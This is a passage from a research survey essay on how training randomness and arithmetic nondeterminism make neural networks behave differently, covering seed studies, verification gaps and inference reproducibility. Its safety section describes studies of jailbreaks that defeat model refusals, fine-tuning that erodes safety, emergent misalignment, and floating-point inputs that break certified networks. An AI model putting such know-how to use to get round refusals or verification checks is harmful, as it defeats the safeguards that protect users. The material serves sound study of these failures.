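They repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version and three seeds. The error rates spanned 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The range between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs, so 2.66 is not directly comparable with the smaller model's 8.57. If we adjust for this by assuming the error rates follow a bell curve, the larger model's spread was a little under half that of the smaller one, though this is a rough estimate with so few runs.

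The study mainly aimed to measure differences between groups of speakers. The error rate for Black speakers, for whom the model performed worst, varied by 4.68 points across seeds. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in their main measure of inequality between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. But compression accounted for most of the variation for gender (87.5%) and age (90.8%).

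More varied training data weakened the effect. With 460 hours of audio, changing the seed produced more spread than compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, including more difficult recordings, it did so in only 6. Training for longer, with three passes through the 460 hours instead of one, increased the spread in group differences, while the error rate on LibriSpeech stayed the same. The study covers one family of models, in English, and does not include training from scratch, where random initial weights would add further variation.

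### Where language models were stable

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports less divergence between training runs. It assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. The models then answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as school science, a task for which they had no specific training.

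Within each model size, nearly all seeds gave similar average accuracy. On the four tests where all sizes did better than chance, van der Wal and colleagues found only two runs more than two standard deviations from the average, both at 410 million parameters. The training loss had also spiked in both runs, so a developer who watched the loss would have had a warning.

The models had similar scores but agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four options chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. These small models got many questions wrong, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

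Measures of gender bias varied considerably between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this mostly reflects unreliable benchmarks. Unreliable benchmarks may also explain part of the variation in the BERT results, but not all of it, because noise in a benchmark would not make networks from the same pretraining run resemble each other.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which tests how language models learn grammar, also finds that results are mostly stable across seeds. It compares three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up, after converting accuracy into a learning score between 0 and 1. The median gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring seeds was 0.020, and 90% of the gaps were at most 0.160. The few phenomena with larger gaps tended to be ones that the models had learned less well, such as one with an average accuracy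 of 75.2% and an average gap of 0.177. This fits the pattern in HANS, where the networks agreed when the task was easy or hard for all of them and varied most in between.

### Runs that either succeed or fail

A standard deviation is a poor summary if runs fall into separate groups, because few runs may have an accuracy near the average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not, with few runs in between.

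Zhao and colleagues also found the clusters in a continuous measure of error, so the clusters were not an artefact of marking each sum right or wrong. As models became larger, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but a researcher who trained only one model per size might see a sudden jump from failure to success.

For a more realistic model, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training with 80 different seeds. A tenth of the training data came from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options, and the rest was news text. One group of models scored close to 0% on MMLU because they had not learned to answer in the required format. Another group scored at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. When they used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, or gave the smaller model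 more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 runs scored around 25% or above.

The training data included MMLU questions, so this is not a clean test of off-distribution behaviour. But it shows that a larger model or more relevant data can make a result reliable when it would otherwise depend on chance.

### Which object an agent seeks

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent and training strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to follow either colour or shape. During training, following either one would have earned the same rewards.

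Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this choice by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and observing them for more than 10 million episodes. When they retrained an agent 100 times with different seeds, most of the agents went to the yellow gem rather than a red line, which looks like a preference for colour. When the line was green, some of the same agents reliably went to it and others to the yellow gem, and both groups moved through the maze efficiently.

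The explanation is that the network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channel. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using either channel, and earns the same reward in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that agents learn to detect the goal through a particular channel and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. "Colour" and "shape", the two goals that a human observer would consider, do not describe the alternatives well.

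The large number of agents also revealed rare behaviour. In a version where the goal was a white line, one agent out of 512 preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it was fully capable of reaching either. If such an agent occurs about once in 512 runs, ten runs would have a 2% chance of producing one.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found more regularity in a similar maze. Agents were trained to seek one object, or to seek one and then, in a second stage, another. They were then offered pairs of unfamiliar objects. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, and goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. A simple model of the training history predicted much of this behaviour. The study trained only one agent for each training pipeline, so it does not measure the effect of the seed. But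 if the seed had determined most choices, a prediction based only on the pipeline would have failed.

### Refusals and other safety-relevant behaviour

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed seed study of a safety behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. Developers usually test one trained model against such prompts. Chang and colleagues asked whether a second model, trained the same way on the same data, would fail on the same prompts.

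Chang and colleagues started with 75 existing models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 collections of data with three seeds for each. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each of these responded 20 times to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, and an automatic judge recorded how often it refused. For any two models, they then calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates across the prompts and corrected it for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

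| What the two models share | Average correlation | Prompts that reliably defeat one model and also reliably defeat the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same pretraining data, different pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Different pretraining data and run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Here, a prompt reliably defeats a model if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. Most of the fall in agreement between models occurred when the pretraining run changed, and changing the data as well lowered it little further. This held for all 25 datasets. A model's refusals always identified which of 75 pretraining runs it came from, and its refusals on 50 randomly chosen prompts did so 98% of the time. Even a new run with the original seed on different hardware matched the original only slightly better than a run with a new seed did.

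For the overall refusal rate, by contrast, the choice of data explained about 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%, although all these estimates have wide margins of error. A developer could therefore learn something from one model about a pipeline's average refusal rate, but much less about which prompts the next model will fail to refuse.

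Chang and colleagues matched the models by how they were made, not by held-out score, so their study is a looser test of underspecification than the image experiments. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the estimated average rate of non-refusal from 52.8% to 27.8%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses without knowing which model had produced them, to check whether these mistakes had created the effect. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more than models from different runs.

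Later stages of training also add variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two language models on harmless instructions, with five seeds for each set-up, and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this gap may come from random sampling of the responses. With every seed, fine-tuning made the models considerably more likely to comply.

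The evidence is thinner for very large models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They tested 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters, with two fine-tuning seeds each. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one. In Llama-3.1-70B, one of those three, insecure code lowered the score on a ten-point alignment scale with both seeds, by 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 (significant). A significant effect with only one seed therefore does not show that the seed determines whether misalignment occurs.

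Other studies report stable results. *HARC* (2026) retrains a safety method with three seeds and finds that its main conclusions, including better resistance to adversarial prompts, hold for all of them. This is compatible with the findings of Chang and colleagues, because average resistance can stay constant while the particular prompts that succeed change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varies the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task to look for alternative solutions, and finds no strong runs with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If that result holds more widely, this kind of misalignment is more like the shared failure on passive sentences than the results on swapped sentences, which varied between runs, and retraining would not fix it.

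### Few seeds and deliberately hard tests

The computing needed to train large models limits what researchers can learn about them in this way. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each using about 15,000 hours of time on an A100 processor. For this reason, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its experiments and three seeds for one important set-up with 3 billion parameters. The main benefit of its method was stable across the three seeds, but a smaller benefit, in recalling text word for word, appeared with two and reversed with the third.

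Three agreeing runs are weak evidence that a behaviour is universal. Suppose that a fraction q of all seeds lead to some unwanted behaviour. The chance that k independent runs all lack it is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction q of training runs, the chance that k independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)^k, which is above 5% unless q is larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Three runs without the behaviour are therefore compatible with it occurring in up to 63% of runs, ten with up to 26%, and 100 with up to 3%. It is easier to show that variation exists with a few seeds than to rule it out. A few seeds can also show that a reported improvement may be too small to trust. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for instance, retraining a language model with new seeds produced about twice as much variation as the usual error bar on its test score allows for.

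The choice of stress tests creates a bias in the other direction. HANS consists of sentences written to defeat a shortcut, and McCoy and colleagues concentrated on the one category out of six in which the networks varied most. The ImageNet experiment used photographs with the highest available level of corruption, and the refusal study used deliberately adversarial prompts. The spread on such inputs cannot be taken as the spread a user would meet on an average day. No one has drawn a representative sample of "new kinds of input", and it is not obvious what such a sample would be, since that depends on where the network will operate.

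## How training randomness selects one network

A single seed usually controls several random choices. These include the initial weights, the data order, dropout and often augmentation, such as randomly flipping, shifting or partly covering images.

Training also varies in a way that the seed doesn't control. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so the total of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which it adds them. If it kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but adding the two 4s first would give 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training, split such sums among many parallel units and can combine the partial results in a different order on each run.

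### One source is enough

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. When training lasted 64 passes through the data, varying any one of these sources was enough to produce the full variation in accuracy between networks. For example, varying the initial weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 when all three varied. When training lasted only four passes, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45.

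Even a much smaller change has this effect. Jordan multiplied one initial weight by 1.001 and left everything else the same. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. So the variation comes more from the training process, which amplifies any small difference, than from any particular source.

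Training randomness can also change how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One checks only that the string has equally many opening and closing brackets, and the other also checks that they are properly nested. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but improper nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On the test strings, changing only the initial weights or only the data order often moved the score by 10 points or more, and occasionally by over 90. Initial weights and data order had about equal influence.

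### How quickly sensitivity fades

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when during training a small disturbance matters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network up to time t.
2. Copy it and slightly change the copy's weights.
3. Train both to the end on the same data in the same order, with no other randomness.
4. Measure the loss barrier between the two results.

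To find the barrier, they mix the two final sets of weights, w and w′, in every proportion α from 0 to 1 and compute the loss L of each mixture. The barrier is the largest value of

L(αw + (1−α)w′) − αL(w) − (1−α)L(w′).

For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. If each possible set of weights is a location in a landscape and the loss is the height there, a barrier is a ridge between two valleys, or loss basins.

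With a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. After 0.5% of training, small changes produced much lower barriers. After half of training, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Wider networks, larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate (the size of each weight change) made training more stable. However, a wider, shallower network with a slower learning rate increase was still sensitive to changes at the start of training.

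A barrier can arise even between two networks that compute the same map, if their units are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering that would align each pair, but this did not lower the barriers. The search is approximate and could have missed a better alignment. But it somewhat lowers barriers between networks with unrelated initial weights, so its failure here suggests that the maps differ.

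Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually more stable, but longer pretraining does not always help. On two of five language tasks, BERT was more sensitive when fine-tuned from its final pretrained version than from earlier ones.

### Riddled basins

Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* that recording a network's initial weights to more decimal places may hardly help someone reproduce it. They study basins of attraction, each of which is the set of starting weights from which training ends in the same place. A basin is riddled if every starting point in it has points arbitrarily close by that lead somewhere else.

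Their argument begins with symmetry. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain identical. Training that starts in this "subspace" of matching weights therefore never leaves it. Riddling can occur under these conditions:

- Within the subspace there is a chaotic attractor, a region where the weights keep moving without settling into a repeating pattern. On average, this region also draws in weights from outside the subspace.
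- The region contains exceptional points where the pull reverses, so that training which starts just outside the subspace there moves away from it.
- There is another attractor elsewhere that the escaping runs can reach.

The exceptional points are infinitely rare, but the chaotic motion spreads their escape routes throughout the basin.

Ly and Gong checked these conditions in a network with four weights. They then measured the probability f(ε) that two starting points a distance ε apart lead to different destinations. For small ε,

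f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

If the border between basins were smooth, φ would be 1, and halving ε would halve the probability. The reported φ is 0.0126, so halving the probability requires dividing ε by 2^(1/0.0126), or nearly 10²⁴.

They also trained a deep image classifier on handwritten digits, half of which had random labels, and found that φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude. They repeated the experiment on an ordinary processor with repeatable arithmetic, which rules out rounding differences between runs as the cause. Among networks that differed from a reference network by the smallest storable change to a single weight, 60.7% reached one particular destination. The probability that exactly one of two such networks reaches it is 2 × 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.477.

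Where basins are riddled, an almost exact copy of the initial weights is little better than a rough one for reproducing the trained network. An exact copy still reproduces it if the data order and arithmetic are also identical. Ly and Gong also claim that no algorithm can predict where training will lead from every starting point. This claim applies to idealised training that can go on forever. Real training stops, so we can find its result by running it.

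The practical importance of riddling is less certain. In the digit experiment, a destination is defined by which units in the last hidden layer have shut down, not by the network's answers, and the theory does not predict how much accuracy will vary. The evidence that large language models have riddled basins is mainly that they show similar symptoms, such as variation that persists after tiny changes. Riddling also implies that some sensitivity remains until the end of training, but Kwok and colleagues found no barriers after small late changes. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because two networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual inputs.

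### Shortcuts and loss basins in BERT

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) linked loss basins to behaviour using the 100 BERT networks that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned. They took the five networks that did best and the five that did worst on HANS sentence pairs that share the same words, and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the line between each pair of networks. Two good networks were well connected, as were two bad ones, but a barrier of higher loss separated good networks from bad ones.

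Juneja and colleagues then grouped all the networks by the largest barrier on any part of the line between them. Group membership predicted HANS performance much better than the sharpness of the valley around each network, a property that some researchers associate with good generalisation. The better networks still used a shortcut, in that they tended to accept any phrase that formed a grammatical unit of the first sentence. For example, a network using this shortcut would accept that "if the doctor called, the lawyer left" implies "the doctor called", which it does not. The worse networks largely ignored sentence structure and compared the sets of words.

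More training did not reliably move networks from one basin to another. In a similar experiment on recognising duplicate questions, networks near the boundary sometimes moved into the better group, while those well inside either group became more firmly part of it.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) located the difference within BERT by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measuring accuracy on MNLI. Joining a good network to a bad one barely reduced accuracy if the join came early, but reduced it significantly if the join came after about three quarters of the layers. The networks therefore seem to process sentences similarly at first and diverge near the end.

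These findings suggest that the seed can select one of a few distinct strategies rather than a point on a smooth range. They also show that ordinary data can help distinguish the strategies, given access to the weights, even when overall scores are nearly equal. The scores still gave some information, because Juneja and colleagues found that the distributions of MNLI performance also differed between the two groups.

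### Why much of the variation in test scores is harmless

Jordan argues that variation between runs usually matters less than it appears to. Across 60,000 full training runs on CIFAR-10, the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, which suggests that their advantage was mainly specific to the images used to pick them.

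The reason is that two networks with the same true error rate can make their mistakes on different examples. Let eᵢ be 1 if a network gets test example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The test error on n examples is the average of the eᵢ, and its variance over seeds is

(1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ).

The n terms with i = j are the variances of single errors. Let v be their average over the data distribution. The other n(n−1) terms are covariances, which measure whether the same networks tend to fail on both examples. Let σ² be the variance of the networks' true error rates. A true error rate is an average over all possible examples, so σ² equals the average covariance between two independently drawn examples. Averaged over possible test sets, the variance of the test error is therefore

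v/n + (1 − 1/n) · σ².

The term v/n is finite-sample noise, which shrinks as the test set grows. The rest is true variation between networks. To estimate σ², Jordan subtracts the measured noise, (1/n²) · Σ Var(eᵢ), from the observed variance and multiplies the result by n/(n−1).

| Networks and test | Observed standard deviation (points) | Estimated true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
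| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The last two rows come from fine-tuning each model 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. True variation accounts for about 7% of the observed variance for BERT-base (0.21²/0.80²) and 86% for BERT-large. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for both models, so nearly all the difference between them lies in the true variation. Retraining BERT-base and keeping the best run would mostly select for luck on the test, while doing the same with BERT-large could find a better network.

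"Harmless" here refers to the error rate. The CIFAR-10 networks have almost the same true accuracy but disagree on about 5% of test images, so they compute different functions.

### Why this does not carry over to shifted data

The formula holds for any distribution of test examples, but σ² must be measured again for each distribution. Jordan did this with 1,000 ImageNet classifiers. The true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.071 on a newer collection meant to match them. It was much higher on sets designed to differ from the training images: 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on a set of artistic renderings and 0.257 on sketches.

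Since σ² is an average covariance, it is large when a network's errors tend to occur together. Suppose each network has a 50% chance of getting any given example wrong. If the errors are independent, every network has a true error rate near 50% and σ is close to zero. If instead half the networks get every example wrong and the other half get every example right, σ is 50 percentage points. HANS resembles the second case, because a network that relies on a shortcut fails on many sentences for the same reason.

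The cause of the extra variation on shifted images is unknown. Jordan points to a theory, based on a simpler kind of model, in which behaviour outside the range of the training data depends more on the initial weights. For example, if an input feature is always zero during training, the data never change its weight, so the weight keeps its random starting value unless something else alters it. That value has no effect on the output until the network is used on an input where the feature is not zero.

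The variation in these image experiments is modest, and two networks would only occasionally differ by more than a point on sketches. But a developer could not solve the problem by searching for a seed that is robust in general. Performance on sketches was somewhat related to performance on artistic renderings, many of which are also sketch-like, but almost unrelated to performance on ObjectNet.

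### What narrows the choice

The most reliable way to remove a particular kind of variation is to build a constraint into the architecture. A network F is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way, F(gx) = gF(x) for every rotation g. If the correct answer y also rotates with the input, then

‖F(gx) − gy‖ = ‖g(F(x) − y)‖ = ‖F(x) − y‖,

because rotation does not change lengths. The error is therefore the same in every orientation. The proof does not depend on the weights, so it covers every seed.

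In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) tested this with networks that predict the effects of actions. The networks trained on a simulated block-pushing task with a limited range of orientations. Across five seeds, the equivariant network's error in the worst unseen orientation was always 1.00 times its error in familiar ones. For an ordinary network, the ratio ranged from 9.8 to 15.2, with a median of 12.7. Wang also used five independently trained networks of each kind to plan the pushes. In unseen orientations, the average error in the block's angle rose by 9.6° with the ordinary networks and fell by 1.0° with the equivariant ones.

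This guarantee only makes the error equal across orientations, and the error can still be large. In one three-dimensional task, the equivariant network's error was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The equivariant networks also had no advantage in familiar orientations, and networks trained from different seeds can still differ in overall error. The guarantee requires the physical task to have the symmetry, and exact equality in planning requires the planning algorithm to have it too.

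Training on broader data can have much of the same effect, but doesn't guarantee it. Wang found that the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46 when the ordinary networks trained on rotated examples from the full range. Augmentation can also reduce variation on ordinary data, even though it adds randomness to training. Jordan found that removing augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times higher without augmentation than with the smaller training set.

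A stronger inductive bias, the pipeline's tendency to favour some solutions over others, can also help. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found that LSTMs, older networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, all leaned towards the nesting rule, while Transformers varied widely. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the Transformers' behaviour more consistent. Every one-layer Transformer trained with it learned to count brackets, whereas 18 of 30 trained without it judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone.

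However, training that consistently selects one rule can select the wrong one. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer Transformers but counting in those with one or three layers, so a developer who used it to encourage nesting might have made nesting less likely. It is also important to measure behaviour rather than the stability of the weights. Kwok and colleagues found that weight decay made their image classifiers more sensitive to small disturbances, yet in the bracket experiment it reduced the variety of rules that networks learned.

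### Fixing the seed and constraining the pipeline

Training again with the same seed produces the same network if the data, software and arithmetic also stay the same. This helps with finding bugs and checking other people's results, but it gives no reason to prefer the network that the seed produces. If a BERT model trained with one seed relies on word overlap, retraining it with that seed will reproduce the shortcut.

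The repeatability is also easily lost. Correcting one label, updating a software library or moving to different hardware can have much the same effect as drawing a new seed. This happened when Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run on different hardware.

Constraining the pipeline makes the choice of network less arbitrary because different seeds then produce more similar networks. The developer can check this by retraining with several seeds. For a property such as equivariance, the developer can instead prove that it holds for every seed, including one that nobody recorded.

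## Whether freezing the weights settles the question

By the time a network goes into use, training is usually over and the weights sit unchanged in a file. This suggests an objection to the whole problem:

1. Fixed weights and fixed arithmetic determine one function.
2. A formal semantics needs only a function.
3. So an installed network has a fixed meaning, and the seed that led to it is irrelevant.

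If both premises are true, a formal model can represent the network by the function f(w, ·) and ignore the other three candidates. Existing tools already work this way. A neural network verifier takes a file of weights and tries to prove a statement of the form

x ∈ A ⇒ f(x) ∈ B,

where A is a set of inputs and B is a set of acceptable outputs. It has no use for the seed.

### The formula and the program

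Verifiers usually analyse a function on the real numbers. The computer runs a floating-point program, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to the output of each unit:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

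On the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that the formula never decreases therefore does not hold for the program that computes it.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its notation. It presents a framework for proving facts about networks in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. If G is a network's graph of operations, ⟦G⟧ with the subscript ℝ is its denotation on the real numbers, and with the subscript Float32 it is the denotation in 32-bit arithmetic. One file of weights therefore has at least two denotations, even without considering randomness in training. Converting the file to another format can add more. For example, two programs may treat the edges of an image differently, and a proof about one does not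 apply to the other.

Researchers have known for some years that such gaps can invalidate proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents a method that searches for inputs on which a pretrained network violates a property that a verifier has certified. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the real-number function, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of the running program. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They also construct networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

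Those networks are deliberate worst cases, and the gap seems much smaller for ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues took networks from a verification competition, translated them into C code, and reran the known counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the property being checked. The violation disappeared in only 2 of 208 problems.

One remedy is to verify the program instead of the formula, but the tools for this are not yet dependable. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose tools for checking C code on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks. The tools reached a definite verdict in 1,018 of 7,296 runs, and 225 of those verdicts (22%) were wrong. In 215 cases the tool reported a fault that did not exist, which wastes effort but is not dangerous. The other ten errors all came from one tool, which passed faulty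 code as safe. Seven of the eight tools solved none of the problems in the two groups taken from the competition, which have larger networks. Most robustness proofs come from specialised verifiers, which were not among these tools, so the 22% error rate does not apply to those proofs.

Another remedy is to leave a margin. Let f(x) be the amount by which the correct output beats its nearest rival according to the formula, and let r(x) be the same amount as the program computes it. Suppose that rounding never changes the result by more than η on the set A:

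|r(x) − f(x)| ≤ η for all x in A.

If a verifier proves f(x) > η on A, then r(x) > 0 on A, so the program also gives the correct output. It is difficult to find an η that is both reliable and small. Szász and colleagues mention a promising alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep the rounding error within a known bound.

### The same file on different machines

The output of a network with frozen weights can also depend on the hardware that runs it. In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, verifiers receive a common set of networks and properties, and for each property a tool can claim a proof or supply a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, and so violate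 the property on one machine but not on another.

The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that came within one millionth of a violation. The tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions. In the main track, the number of results that counted as incorrect, or lacked a counterexample, rose from 62 to 495, mostly because of one tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tolerance changes the problem. One tool may correctly prove the original property while another finds an input that violates only the relaxed version, so the increase does not mean that the tools made hundreds more mistakes.

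For 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If an input came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that found it earned full points, but the input could not be used to reject another tool's claim of a proof. These rules make the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of a borderline counterexample still depends on the implementation. Disputes over such cases are rare for the best tools, however. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track and had one result marked incorrect.

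### Language models and other people's requests

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even with sampling switched off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the main cause is not the unpredictable order of parallel additions, a common explanation and one that can also make two training runs differ. In its test, one matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a GPU gave results that were identical to the last digit.

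The main cause is variation in batch size. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. The routines that add up long lists of numbers divide the work differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding differs too. The server returns the same answers when it is given exactly the same set of requests, but a user doesn't control how many other people are using it.

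In formal terms, the server computes a function g(x, b) of the prompt x and the batch size b, and the user supplies only x. If b is random and independent of the prompt, the user faces the stochastic map

k(y|x) = Σ P(b), with the sum over every b for which g(x, b) = y.

An installed network can give different outputs for the same input even when its weights are frozen. Szász and colleagues prefer not to assign probabilities to this variation. They define the installed network as a map from each input to the set of outputs that have a probability above zero, and require every output in the set to be safe. This map is a multivalued function of the kind that fits into a Markov category.

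Small rounding differences can have large effects because each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examines the influence of batch size and the number and type of GPUs. In models that write out their reasoning, a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy. Sampling does not avoid the problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the effect as a shift in the token probabilities, so the stochastic map from which the software samples also varies.

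One of several fixes is a set of batch-invariant routines from Thinking Machines Lab, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which repeated runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions with the ordinary routines and only one with the new routines. The new routines are slower, and one task took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving system, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

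The slowdown can be larger when only some users need reproducible answers. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request forced its whole batch onto the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text with the fast routines, checks it reproducibly and redoes any part that fails the check, so the extra work falls mainly on the requests that need it. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones also removes most of the variation.

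These methods fix the function only for a particular set-up. *DiFR* (2025) notes that batch-invariant routines give identical results when the model, software and device stay the same, but that real services often mix different kinds of GPU and software. Two implementations can each be repeatable and still give different results. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses this by restricting the scaling factors in 8-bit integer arithmetic to powers of two. Integer sums are exact in any order if they do not overflow, and multiplying a binary number by a power of two normally needs no rounding.

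The premise about arithmetic is therefore true if "fixed arithmetic" includes the precision, the order of operations, the software, the device and the batch size. These are easy to fix for the network beside the machine, which serves one camera on one chip. Fixing them is harder for a large public service, but there are known engineering solutions. Any flaw in the frozen-weights argument would therefore have to be in another part of it.

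### Knowing the function and knowing that it is right

A semantics needs only a function, because a function is enough to calculate how the network and the relay behave together. A safety proof also needs a fact about that function, for example that f(x) = 1 whenever x shows a person in the machine's way. Freezing the weights ensures that this statement is either true or false, but does not show which it is.

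A verifier can sometimes determine whether a trained network meets a requirement. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is a standard test problem for verifiers. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write down a region of dangerous states and the advice that is acceptable there. A proof then covers every state in the region, including states that never occurred in the training data. If the proof succeeds, underspecification no longer matters for that requirement.

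Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a person. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually prove a more modest property called local robustness. They take a particular image c and try to show that the network gives the same label to every x with

‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε,

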